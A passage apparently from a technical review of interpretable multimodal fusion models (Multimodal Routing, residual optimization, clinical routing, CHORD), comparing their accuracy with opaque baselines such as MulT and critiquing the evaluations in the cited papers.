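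Measures based on Shapley values, which also underlie SHAP, describe the model more openly. InterSHAP reports the percentage of a model's output behaviour that comes from cross-modal interactions. *MSCR* (2026) proposes a training method that raised this percentage in all three settings tested without changing the architecture, so the percentage depends on training as well as design. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the idea to single predictions and gives each pair of image patch and word a number, which is positive if the two reinforce each other and negative if they interfere. It takes 17.5 seconds per example on a laptop chip with the smallest number of samples reported, which is acceptable for individual cases but slow for a whole benchmark.

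*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) analyses 20 large vision-language models on six benchmarks. It finds that synergy was relatively dominant on some benchmarks, while information from the text alone was dominant on others. This balance can differ even between benchmarks with similar aims. POPE and Reefknot both test whether a model describes things that are not in the image, but models relied more on synergy for POPE and more on the text for Reefknot.

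*Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025) examines 23 benchmarks and finds that dependence on single modalities and on their combination varies substantially, even between categories of the same benchmark. It also finds that attempts to stop models from answering using only the text have often let them answer using only the image. An accuracy gap of 2 points on such a benchmark could therefore mean a loss of 2 points on every type of question, or 20 points on the tenth of questions that need both modalities and none on the rest.

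## How much accuracy does explicit routing cost?

A routing model computes one vector for each modality and each combination of modalities. For each input, it then sets how much weight each vector gets for each possible answer. For the sarcastic review, text and sound in combination might get most of the weight, while for a plainly worded complaint the text alone might get nearly all of it. This section starts with Multimodal Routing because Tsai and colleagues compared it directly with MulT.

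### How Multimodal Routing works

MulT encoders first turn text, sound and facial measurements into seven feature vectors, one for each modality or combination of modalities. Along with each 64-number vector fᵢ, the encoder returns an activation pᵢ, which indicates how strongly feature i is present in the input. A sigmoid function keeps pᵢ between 0 and 1.

Every possible answer j also has a vector of 64 numbers, cⱼ, which Tsai and colleagues call a concept, so seven-class sentiment has seven concepts. The numbers are unnamed, so these concepts are not human-readable like those in concept-based models. A learned matrix Wᵢⱼ projects feature i into the space of concept j, giving uᵢⱼ = fᵢWᵢⱼ.

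1. Divide each feature equally among the J concepts, so that every routing coefficient rᵢⱼ is 1/J, and compute a starting value for each concept.
2. Compare each projected feature with each concept and recompute the coefficients: rᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢⱼ · cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢₖ · cₖ)
3. Update each concept: cⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Tsai and colleagues use two iterations.

The score for answer j is the dot product of cⱼ with a learned vector oⱼ. Since cⱼ is a sum over features, so is the score:

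scoreⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ (oⱼ · uᵢⱼ)

Each of the seven terms is one feature's contribution. A feature contributes a lot when it is active (high pᵢ), agrees with this concept more than with the others (high rᵢⱼ) and has a projection that points in the direction of oⱼ. Each feature's coefficients add up to one across the concepts, so a feature that strongly supports "very positive" has little weight left for the other labels. The idea comes from capsule networks, image-recognition networks in which groups of neurons pass their output to the groups they agree with.

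### One routing step by hand

The sarcastic review example has two labels (positive and negative) and three features (text, voice, and the two combined). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose every vector is a single number and each oⱼ is 1. Suppose also that the text projects to 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the voice to 0 and 1, and the combination to 0 and 2. The recording is poor, so the voice has an activation of 0.5, while the other two features have activations of 1.

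With all coefficients at ½, the concepts start at

c(positive) = ½ × (1×1 + 0.5×0 + 1×0) = 0.5
c(negative) = ½ × (1×0 + 0.5×1 + 1×2) = 1.25

The text's similarity to the positive concept is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its similarity to the negative one is 0 × 1.25 = 0. Its new coefficient for positive is therefore e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0) = 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for negative. The same calculation for the other features gives this table:

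| Feature | Activation | Coefficients (positive, negative) | Contribution to positive | Contribution to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Voice | 0.5 | 0.22, 0.78 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Text and voice | 1 | 0.08, 0.92 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Total | | | 0.62 | 2.24 |

A softmax over the two totals gives an 83% probability of "negative", and most of the negative score comes from text and voice in combination. Iterating strengthens whatever agreement the first pass found, so a second iteration raises the totals to 0.65 and 2.43 and the probability to 86%.

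Tsai and colleagues' plots for individual videos can mislead because they show pᵢrᵢⱼ and leave out the last factor, oⱼ · uᵢⱼ. For the negative label in the table's example, pᵢrᵢⱼ is 0.38 for the text and 0.39 for the voice, so the two would look about equally important, even though the text adds nothing to the negative score. This is a fault of the plots rather than the model, since the full contributions are easy to compute from the formula.

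One of their plots shows the weights for a speaker who introduces the film *Sweeney Todd*, frowns while mentioning that it is a musical and advises people who dislike musicals not to see it. The correct label is neutral, and text and face combined have the largest weight for that label. Tsai and colleagues also average the coefficients over the whole dataset. For the most negative label, the average coefficient of sound alone had a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.75, far above the 0.14 expected from an equal split among seven labels. For the most positive label, the interval for text and sound combined was 0.73 to 0.90.

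### The comparison with MulT

The 2020 comparison included two simpler readable models. The first is Multimodal Routing with a single iteration. The second, which Tsai and colleagues call a generalised additive model (GAM), keeps the activations but drops the routing coefficients, so it adds up the seven features and applies one linear step. Four of those features combine modalities, so this GAM is not a sum of single-modality terms. All figures below are accuracies in per cent.

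| Test | MulT | Multimodal Routing | One iteration | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI sentiment, seven classes | 51.8 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.6 |
| CMU-MOSEI sentiment, two classes | 82.5 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| IEMOCAP, happy | 90.7 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| IEMOCAP, sad | 86.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| IEMOCAP, angry | 87.4 | 87.9 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| IEMOCAP, neutral | 72.4 | 70.4 | 67.1 | 67.4 |

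On CMU-MOSEI sentiment, Multimodal Routing trailed MulT in accuracy by 0.2 points with seven classes and 0.8 with two. On IEMOCAP, it trailed by 3.4 points for happy, 1.0 for sad and 2.0 for neutral, but led by 0.5 for angry, for an average loss of about 1.5 points. For happy, routing's error rate was 12.7%, against 9.3% for MulT, a relative increase of 37%. Its accuracy on that emotion only equalled that of RAVEN, an older opaque network.

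These gaps mostly measure the accuracy lost by making fusion readable, since the features come from MulT encoders (though deeper ones than in the MulT paper). Routing can compute much the same things as MulT, so the loss on "happy" probably comes from training or chance rather than from a limit on what the model can express.

Chance could easily explain the gap of 1 to 3 points, because IEMOCAP is a small dataset and Tsai and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) trained one routing network on IEMOCAP six times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 71.6%. Their task was harder (choosing one of four emotions rather than answering four yes-or-no questions), so the same spread may not apply to the 2020 figures, but it still makes such a small gap look very uncertain.

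They also tested whether spreading the routing over more sub-networks improves accuracy. Their network has seven sub-networks, but its routing weights had collapsed so that a typical input used the equivalent of only 1.9. Adding cross-attention between the modalities before the router raised this to 3.3. Mean accuracy went from 66.5% to 67.8%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4.7 to +7.3 points. The experiment can't rule out a gain of a few points, but it gives no reason to assume that more evenly spread weights make a model more accurate. The weights also can't be used to learn about the modalities, because all seven sub-networks receive the same fused vector.

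The GAM trails MulT by about 3 points on CMU-MOSEI and 2.2 to 5.0 on IEMOCAP, a larger gap than Multimodal Routing's on every row of the table. The GAM also has features for all the combinations, so a lack of cross-modal information can't explain the difference. Tsai and colleagues credit the iterative weights. Removing the second iteration, which adds no parameters, lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 0.5 points on the two sentiment tests and by 1.5 to 4.4 points on IEMOCAP. This is decent evidence that iterating helps. Oddly, the version with one iteration was less accurate than the GAM on three of the four IEMOCAP emotions, even though it adapts its weights to each input and the GAM has no coefficients to adapt. Either a single pass of routing lowers accuracy on this dataset or the differences are partly noise.

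CMU-MOSEI also has labels for six emotions, and here accuracy is a poor guide. Every model in the comparison scored exactly 91.7% for surprise, because, as Tsai and colleagues explain, every model had learned to answer "not surprised" each time. The same almost certainly happened with fear, where every model scored 90.5%. The F1 scores for fear look respectable at 86.0, but that is what a constant "no" would earn if the F1 is an average over "yes" and "no" weighted by how common they are. With 90.5% of clips free of fear, the F1 for "no" is 0.95, the F1 for "yes" is zero, and the weighted average is 0.905 × 0.95 = 0.86. Only the other four emotions can distinguish the models:

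| CMU-MOSEI emotion (F1) | MulT | Multimodal Routing | One iteration | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 71.8 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| Sad | 73.2 | 72.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| Angry | 73.4 | 72.8 | 69.1 | 69.7 |
| Disgusted | 83.2 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 80.7 |

Multimodal Routing trailed MulT by 0.6 to 2.4 points, about 1.3 on average, and the GAM trailed MulT by about 3.5. The order was reversed for accuracy on sadness, where the GAM scored 76.2%, Multimodal Routing 76.0% and MulT 75.7%.

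The origin of MulT's emotion scores is unclear. Tsai and colleagues say they left MulT out of this comparison because its paper did not report results on these labels, yet their table includes a full row for it. Their explanation also suggests that they copied MulT's other scores from the earlier paper instead of retraining the model. If so, the two models' scores come from different experiments, possibly with different amounts of tuning, which is another reason to give little weight to one-point differences.

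### Ten routes through hospital records

*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to intensive care. The model combines structured measurements such as vital signs and laboratory values (L), clinical notes (N) and chest X-rays (I). Each modality has its own encoder: a transformer for sequences of medical events, a language model pretrained on clinical text, and a standard image network.

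The main change is that each pair of modalities has a direction. In the route N←L, cross-attention adds information from the measurements to each chunk of the notes. A small feed-forward network processes the results, which are then averaged into the route's vector. L←N instead adds information from the notes to the measurements. Hooman and colleagues argue that these are different kinds of evidence and that a model should be able to weight them differently. Three modalities give ten routes: one for each modality, six for the directed pairs, and one for all three together, which the model builds from the six pair vectors. With M modalities there are M(M − 1) directed pairs, so the design requires more computation as modalities are added, as Hooman and colleagues acknowledge.

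For patient p, each route r has an activation α between 0 and 1 and, for each label c, a coefficient R. The model then forms

d(p, c) = Σᵣ R(p, r, c) × α(p, r) × e(p, r)

where e is the route's vector, and predicts the label from d. The coefficients add up to one over the routes, whereas in the 2020 model they add up to one over the labels. R therefore shows each route's share of the weight behind one diagnosis. The older coefficient shows each label's share of one feature. The clinical version is easier to read, since a doctor wants to know which sources support a diagnosis, not how the X-ray divides its support among 25 possible ones.

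Hooman and colleagues used patients in MIMIC-IV who had data in all three modalities. They used the first 48 hours of 6,677 intensive-care stays to predict death, and 11,230 full stays to predict 25 groups of diagnoses ("phenotypes"), such as pneumonia and heart failure. They left out discharge summaries because these state the diagnoses.

| Model | Death, AUROC | Death, F1 | Phenotypes, AUROC | Phenotypes, F1 |
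|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fusion | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Late fusion | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.01 |
| TriMF | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.02 |
| MoE-Health | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.43 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |
| Ten-route model | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 |

The routing model scored highest on every measure and led by 3 points of AUROC on both tasks. On both tasks, the ± ranges just meet (0.78 to 0.82 against 0.76 to 0.78 for death), and Hooman and colleagues don't explain how many runs produced them. The comparison is otherwise more careful than most, since all five models had the same encoders, training data and optimisation settings, although those settings may suit some designs better than others.

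These results don't show how the model would compare with an unrestricted transformer, because none of the four baselines is one. Joint fusion averages the three vectors, and late fusion merges separate predictions. *Missing-modality Enabled Multi-modal Fusion Architecture for Medical Data* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes TriMF as running six layers of self-attention and cross-attention for each pair of modalities, then adding the three pair vectors. No layer lets all three modalities attend to one another. In the original design, a single linear layer follows the addition, so TriMF's score is a sum of three contributions, one per pair. By the definition of transparent fusion used here, TriMF is closer to a transparent model than to an opaque one.

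MoE-Health, the strongest baseline, is a strange choice for this dataset because it was designed for patients with missing data (Wang and Yang, 2025). Such patients are the majority in MIMIC-IV, where only 37.4% of the 31,088 admissions Wang and Yang examined had records, notes and X-rays. The model creates a small network for each combination of modalities in the training data and uses a gate to choose among them. When every patient has all three modalities, only one combination occurs, so the gate has only one network to choose. Hooman and colleagues must have adapted the design, but they don't describe how. Yet they excluded three similar models from the comparison because those models target patients with varying data.

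The result is good evidence that ten weighted routes predict better than simple averaging on these patients. It does not show that routing matches or beats a network like MulT with the same clinical encoders. Hooman and colleagues mention an existing transformer that fuses notes with time series to predict in-hospital death, but they did not run it.

Their ablations, in which they removed one component at a time, suggest that the weights matter a great deal:

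| Version | Death, AUROC | Phenotypes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Concatenation instead of cross-attention | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| No routing coefficients | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| No activations | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Without the coefficients, the model is much like the GAM of 2020, and it loses 8 points on predicting death and 3 on predicting phenotypes. The activations are only ten numbers per patient, but removing them lowers performance on predicting death almost to the level of joint fusion. None of the reduced versions did better than MoE-Health on either task, so the model's lead depends on having all of its parts.

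### Masking a modality

Because the routes are separate, Hooman and colleagues can switch some of them off in a trained model. To simulate a missing X-ray, they disable every route that involves images and rescale the remaining coefficients, without retraining. They present this mainly as a way to audit the model.

Predictions of stroke and related conditions show why masking is useful. The model reached an F1 of 0.61 for these conditions, although only 7% of patients had them, and it gave 40% of its weight to I←N, the route in which notes enrich the image. Someone reading the weights alone might conclude that the X-ray was important, even though a chest X-ray does not show the brain. When Hooman and colleagues masked the images, the F1 fell only to 0.60, but when they masked the notes, it fell to 0.12. The information evidently came from the notes, and they suspect that the model relied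 on particular keywords.

Masking is a less reliable way to measure how much a modality contributes. With structured data alone, the AUROC for death was 0.76. Adding the notes lowered it to 0.74, and adding the images instead lowered it to 0.70, yet all three together gave 0.80. Extra information shouldn't make a well-trained model worse. The drops probably occurred because the model was trained with all ten routes present and never learned to combine only three or four of them. A fair test of what the notes add would require training a separate model without them.

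The drop from 0.80 to 0.74 without X-rays suggests that a model trained only on complete records may lose its accuracy advantage when records are incomplete, as they are for most patients in Wang and Yang's sample. Hooman and colleagues did not report how their baselines performed with a modality missing, so it is unknown how this risk compares with that of other designs.

### Newer routing models

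Recent routing models for sentiment score well above those of 2020, mainly because language encoders have improved. *InstMoE* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses five routes: text, sound, face, text with sound, and text with face. For each input, a router assigns the routes weights that add up to one. On CMU-MOSEI, the model reached a two-class accuracy of 87.96%, against 87.90% for the best listed rival, and had the highest seven-class accuracy, at 55.54%. But the mean absolute error of its ratings was 0.548, worse than five of the six rivals with a reported figure, the best of which had 0.504. Whether routing reduces accuracy here therefore depends on the metric.

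Hu and colleagues took most of the scores for competing models from other papers, and their results don't include MulT. Their 87.96% isn't comparable with MulT's 82.5% from 2019, because their text features come from BERT, a pretrained language model, and MulT's came from older word vectors. Their most useful comparison is an ablation on CH-SIMS v2, a dataset of 4,002 Chinese video clips. Replacing the routes with plain concatenation lowered two-class accuracy from 85.9% to 82.8%. Readable weights did not reduce accuracy in that case, although concatenation is a much weaker baseline than a transformer. Hu and colleagues also report how the weights shift when one modality is degraded, but they label those figures "preliminary placeholders", so the figures can't yet count as evidence.

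In *Text-Anchored Modality Experts with Uncertainty-Guided Routing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), Huang, Lei and colleagues describe a model that always uses the text vector and adds two routed vectors to it, one for sound interpreted using the text and one for face. The weights on these two vectors depend partly on estimates of how reliable each modality is for the clip. Because the weights must add up to one, they can't show that both sound and face were irrelevant. The text encoder is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, so any comparison with MulT's published scores is even less like-for-like than it is for InstMoE.

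*SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it doesn't use neural fusion. It trains seven decision-tree classifiers, one for each of the seven subsets of text, sound and face that Multimodal Routing uses, and weights them for each input using SHAP values. The opaque baseline is a single classifier of the same kind trained on all the features at once. On MELD, a dataset of emotions in conversations, the weighted model had an F1 of 59.8 against the baseline's 60.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. On three-class CMU-MOSEI sentiment, the weighted model scored 65.2 against 64.9, a barely significant difference.

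The near-tie arose because the model gave nearly all the weight to the classifier trained on all three modalities, which is the same as the baseline. Another way of computing the weights spread them almost evenly over the seven classifiers, and F1 on MELD fell by about 3 points to 57.1. The more accurate version's weights therefore revealed little about how much single modalities and pairs could contribute. Routing in neural networks could have the same weakness, since Multimodal Routing and the ten-route model both include a route for all modalities.

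The closest thing to a matched test against free attention is an ablation in *CERD* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its model for brain disorders lets the tokens of four modalities attend to one another freely, then makes separate predictions from all the modalities together, from each modality alone and from each pair. The final probability is an exact weighted sum of these predictions. Removing the separate predictions leaves an opaque model with the same encoders and attention layer, followed by a single classifier.

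The opaque version was less accurate than the full model, scoring 62.5% against 65.7% on ADNI and 61.0% against 63.2% on a dataset of children with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Each figure is a mean of three runs, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 2.3 points, so the gap of −3.3 points on ADNI is fairly convincing and the −2.2 on the ADHD data much less so. Part of the gain may come from training rather than from the sum, because the full model learns from the errors of all eleven predictions and the opaque one from far fewer. The drawback of letting the modalities mix first is that the "MRI" prediction, for example, uses a vector that may already contain information from genetic data or clinical tests.

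## How much accuracy does residual structure cost?

A routing model can give nearly all its weight to the route that sees every modality, in which case its weights reveal little about the other routes. Residual models avoid this by first predicting as much as they can from each modality separately. The terms for combinations of modalities then learn only to correct the remaining errors.

### Multimodal Residual Optimization

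Wörtwein, Sheeber and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Additive Fusion*, call their version Multimodal Residual Optimization (MRO). Its prediction is a sum of three parts:

ŷ = ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + ŷ₃

ŷ₁ = f₁(text) + f₂(sound) + f₃(face)
ŷ₂ = f₄(text, sound) + f₅(text, face) + f₆(sound, face)
ŷ₃ = f₇(text, sound, face)

Each of the seven functions is a separate neural network. They cover the same seven subsets as Multimodal Routing, but no weights change from one input to the next.

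Writing the prediction as a sum doesn't separate anything, because f₇ sees every input and could do all the work. The separation comes from the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L(y, ŷ₁) + L(y, sg(ŷ₁) + ŷ₂) + L(y, sg(ŷ₁ + ŷ₂) + ŷ₃)

Here y is the correct answer, and L measures the error of a prediction (absolute error for ratings, cross-entropy for categories). The operator sg (stop-gradient) leaves a value unchanged but prevents training from adjusting the parameters that produced it. The first term trains the single-modality functions to predict the answer unaided. The second term holds their sum fixed, so training can reduce the error only by changing the pair functions. The third term trains f₇ in the same way.

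The stop-gradient prevents the second and third terms from adjusting the single-modality functions, so these functions learn the same task as they would without the other four functions. Otherwise, the text function might learn to make worse predictions on its own because a pair function would compensate for its errors.

MRO can make any prediction that an ordinary network of the same kind could make, because if f₁ to f₆ all return zero, it reduces to a single network that takes all three modalities as input. Its structure therefore doesn't raise the lowest achievable error, and any loss of accuracy must come from training. Training could also make MRO more accurate, since giving priority to simple terms may reduce overfitting on small datasets, as Wörtwein and colleagues suggest.

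### A correction by hand

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of four kinds of clip, and the only inputs are text and voice. The sarcastic review is the second kind.

| Clip | Correct rating | Text | Voice | Sum | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, warm voice | +3 | +2 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Praise, flat voice | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Plain statement, warm voice | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
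| Plain statement, flat voice | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The sum rates the sarcastic review as mild praise, and no other text and voice scores would lower the total absolute error. Changing the voice from flat to warm raises the correct rating by 5 for praise but only by 2 for a plain statement. A sum must add the same amount in both cases, so its absolute errors across the four kinds of clip total at least 3.

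The pair function takes text and voice together as input, so it can return −3 for praise in a flat voice and 0 for everything else. The review then scores +2 for the words, −1 for the voice and −3 for the combination, which gives the correct total of −2. Someone reading these three numbers would see that the combination changed the score from positive to negative.

Ordinary joint training reduces only the error of the total, so it could produce the same four ratings with text and voice functions that both return 0 and a pair function that returns +3, −2, +1 and −1. The predictions would be just as accurate, but each would appear to come entirely from an interaction between text and voice.

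### Training the parts in sequence

Wörtwein and colleagues also tried a sequential variant. It trains the single-modality functions until they stop improving and freezes them, then does the same for the pair functions, and finally trains f₇.

This resembles gradient boosting, a standard method that builds a model from a series of small learners that each correct the ones before. In gradient boosting, however, each learner predicts the gradient of the loss, which for absolute error gives only the direction of the correction. For the sarcastic review, a boosted learner would learn that the score should go down, but not that it should go down by 3. Boosting usually compensates by using many learners, but a model with one stage each for single modalities, pairs and triples has only three. The sequential variant avoids this problem by training each stage on the actual loss.

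### The comparison on six datasets

The comparison covers ten tasks from six datasets: CMU-MOSI, CMU-MOSEI, the improvised scenes of IEMOCAP, SEWA (German speech), TPOT (recordings in four categories of emotional state) and the 1,300 Instagram posts that Hessel and Lee also used. Arousal is how excited a speaker seems, and valence is how positive the speaker seems. Polarity is the strength of a sentiment, whether positive or negative.

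The opaque baseline is a single network that takes all the modalities at once. "Joint" is the seven-function sum with ordinary training.

| Task | Metric | Single network | Routing | Joint | Sequential | MRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, sentiment | Pearson's r | 0.662 | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.661 |
| CMU-MOSEI, sentiment | Pearson's r | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.727 |
| CMU-MOSEI, polarity | Pearson's r | 0.599 | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.593 | 0.605 |
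| CMU-MOSEI, happiness | Pearson's r | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.630 | 0.641 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | CCC | 0.588 | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.611 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | CCC | 0.647 | 0.655 | 0.624 | 0.603 | 0.634 |
| SEWA, arousal | CCC | 0.317 | 0.263 | 0.293 | 0.292 | 0.304 |
| SEWA, valence | CCC | 0.268 | 0.335 | 0.268 | 0.310 | 0.337 |
| TPOT, emotional state | Accuracy | 0.565 | 0.554 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.574 |
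| Instagram, intent | AUROC | 0.876 | 0.731 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| Mean, as published | | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.599 |

Pearson's r measures how closely predictions and correct ratings follow a straight line. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is also lower when predictions are on the wrong scale or off by a constant amount.

MRO had the highest mean, 1.1 points above the single network. The published mean of 0.595 for routing looks like a mistake, because its ten scores average 0.578. Wörtwein and colleagues also describe five-fold cross-validation for every dataset, but their appendix lists fixed test sets for CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI and the public development set for SEWA.

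MRO was more accurate than the single network on seven of the ten tasks. Its largest lead was 6.9 points, on SEWA valence, and its largest deficit was 1.3 points, on IEMOCAP valence and SEWA arousal. SEWA valence accounts for two thirds of MRO's average lead, which would be 0.4 points without that task, and SEWA has only about 1,900 clips. Wörtwein and colleagues found no task on which another model was significantly better than MRO, but they report significant leads for MRO only over joint training, on SEWA valence and CMU-MOSEI happiness.

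Because of the stop-gradient, the single-modality functions in MRO and in the sequential variant learn exactly the same task. Yet with all the interaction terms removed after training, their mean scores differed by 0.01 (0.587 and 0.577). This gap can come only from the chosen settings, when training stopped, and chance, and it is almost as large as MRO's lead over the single network. The safest reading is that MRO and the single network are about equally accurate.

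Transparency probably isn't the reason routing scored only 0.731 on Instagram intent, 14.5 points below the single network. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, a linear model scored 0.899 on this dataset from the captions alone and 0.736 from the images alone. Routing did no better than the image-only model, so it evidently failed to learn from the text. Its score was also low on the validation data (0.757), so overfitting to the validation set can't explain the result. Over the other nine tasks, routing averaged 0.560, compared with 0.556 for the single network and 0.566 for MRO.

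### How little the interaction terms add

Removing every interaction term lowered MRO's mean from 0.599 to 0.587, practically the same as the single network's 0.588. A plain sum of single-modality scores did about as well as a network that could combine the modalities freely. This agrees with the small effect of EMAP on most unbalanced tasks. It also limits what the comparison can show, because if interactions add only about one point on these tasks, learning them poorly could not lower the mean by much more than that.

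Human ratings suggest that the tasks are mostly additive. Forty crowd workers rated the arousal and valence of 100 IEMOCAP clips from the transcript, from the muted video, from sound filtered to make the words hard to follow, and from all modalities together. A linear combination of the three partial ratings explained 85% of the variance in the full ratings for each. The model's predictions explained only 68% for arousal and 66% for valence. Most of its remaining error on these clips may therefore come from processing each modality poorly rather than from missing interactions between them.

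In one of the exceptions, a speaker says "Oh, my God. That's so dramatic" with a smile and a slight laugh. On a standardised scale of valence, raters gave the words alone −0.70, the sound alone −0.12 and the face alone 1.70. The linear combination predicts 0.74, but raters who had all three gave the clip 1.68. An interaction term would have to add the remaining 0.94.

### Why this is not a test against MulT

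The comparison is well matched by the standards of this literature, because all the models had the same features and Wörtwein and colleagues ran the same exhaustive search over learning rates, layer sizes and other settings for each. The weakness is the opaque baseline. The single network and all seven functions in MRO are multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention. The search allowed at most three hidden layers of at most 100 units, and the MRO networks it selected had between 4,303 and 503,347 parameters.

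MulT is similar in size, but it can match words to moments in the recording, whereas these networks receive one fixed summary of each clip. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, encodes the transcript, while facial movements and acoustic measurements are reduced to averages, medians and measures of spread. If a speaker's voice goes flat only on "masterpiece", neither MRO nor the opaque network it is compared with can link the change to that word.

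Wörtwein and colleagues replaced the perceptrons with transformers on CMU-MOSEI sentiment, but only to measure how well the parts separate, and they reported no accuracy. The method could also work with MulT-style encoders, so a direct test would be straightforward. So far, the near-tie has been shown only for small networks on summarised features.

### LXMERT on top of a linear model

Hessel and Lee made a residual comparison with LXMERT, a pretrained transformer. They froze their linear additive model and fed its class scores into LXMERT's last layer, so LXMERT only had to learn the difference between those scores and the correct labels. They hoped it would then mainly learn interactions.

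| Task (metrics as before) | Examples | Plain LXMERT | LXMERT on linear scores | Linear model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: intent | 1,300 | 83.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| Instagram: I-SEM | 1,300 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 72.8 |
| Instagram: I-CTX | 1,300 | 76.3 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Twitter: T-VIS | 3,900 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 51.3 |
| Reddit: popularity | 87,200 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Twitter: sentiment, smaller set | 600 | 66.4 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
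| Twitter: sentiment, larger set | 4,000 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 76.1 |

The residual version beat plain LXMERT on all seven tasks, by 0.4 to 9.1 points. It gained at least 4.4 points on the four tasks with at most 1,300 examples and less than 2 on the others, which is consistent with the linear model mainly protecting LXMERT from overfitting. But on five of the seven tasks it scored within half a point of the linear model alone, so the transformer added almost nothing. The transformer helped only on T-VIS and the larger Twitter sentiment set.

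The two versions of LXMERT also differ in their inputs, which makes the comparison less fair. The linear model uses features from RoBERTa and, for most tasks, a newer image network than LXMERT's own, while plain LXMERT uses neither. An opaque model with the same features is a better baseline, and Hessel and Lee trained two: a feed-forward network and a support vector machine that can multiply features together. Compared with the better of the two on each task, the residual version is ahead on three tasks and behind on four, with accuracy gaps from −3.4 to 1.4 points.

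This version of LXMERT is also less transparent than MRO. The frozen linear scores can be fully separated into a text part and an image part, but LXMERT takes both inputs and nothing discourages it from correcting how the linear model uses the text alone, so its contribution can't be taken as the effect of an interaction.

### Residual and boosted designs since 2025

Most newer work uses residuals to improve training rather than to make predictions interpretable. *G²D* (2025) describes ReconBoost, which updates one modality at a time so that a strong modality does not crowd out a weak one. *Rethinking Multimodal Learning from the Perspective of Mitigating Classification Ability Disproportion* (2025) adds a series of classifiers for the weak modality, each trained on the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods use boosting to strengthen single modalities, whereas MRO uses its later stages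 for interactions.

*SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) comes closer to MRO. It builds on a network that learns, without labels, to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same input. A linear map predicts the fused vector from the single-modality vectors, and an additional loss trains only what the map fails to predict. Stop-gradients keep this loss from changing the map or the single-modality vectors. Adding the loss to CoMM, an existing method, raised average accuracy from 64.36% to 67.34% on four tasks (respiratory diagnoses, sentiment, humour and sarcasm) without changing the fusion architecture. The final classifier still uses the whole fused vector, so the predictions are no more transparent than before, but the result suggests that training a residual separately need not reduce accuracy.

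Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Pairs Miss for Higher-Order Multimodal Alignment*, present CHORD, whose aim is alignment: giving matching text, sound and video similar vectors so that a search can find one from the others. In the main test, the model receives two modalities of an item and has to find the third. Its score for a candidate is

score = b + r

where b, the "bridge", adds up the candidate's weighted similarity to each of the two known modalities. The residual r multiplies features of all three together and starts at zero. For a given candidate, b is therefore an additive model of the two inputs, and r can supply the interaction.

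CHORD differs from MRO mainly in that it trains the residual to distinguish the right candidate from decoys, which are wrong candidates that the bridge scores as plausible. Models are usually trained with random wrong candidates, but the bridge can reject nearly all of those, which leaves the residual with almost nothing to learn from. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a decoy, a caption contains the French word for apple and the German word for fish, and the accompanying speech is in French. A picture of a fish matches the caption and is compatible with French speech, so the model has to combine all three to determine that the picture should be of an apple.

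They built a dataset of this kind in which one training example in ten needs all three modalities. On such examples, CHORD was 89.6% accurate, against 68.4% for the best of eight rival methods. With ordinary wrong candidates in place of decoys, the same residual reached only 66.9%. MRO has a different loss, so it may not have this problem. Still, a small interaction term in a trained model is weak evidence that the data contain no interactions.

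On real data the residual helped most where one would expect interactions to matter:

| Dataset | Content | Bridge alone | With residual | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD | Sarcasm | 61.2 | 64.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| UR-FUNNY | Humour | 13.0 | 14.5 | 1.5 ± 0.5 |
| SSW60 | Birds, video and sound | 71.0 | 72.3 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
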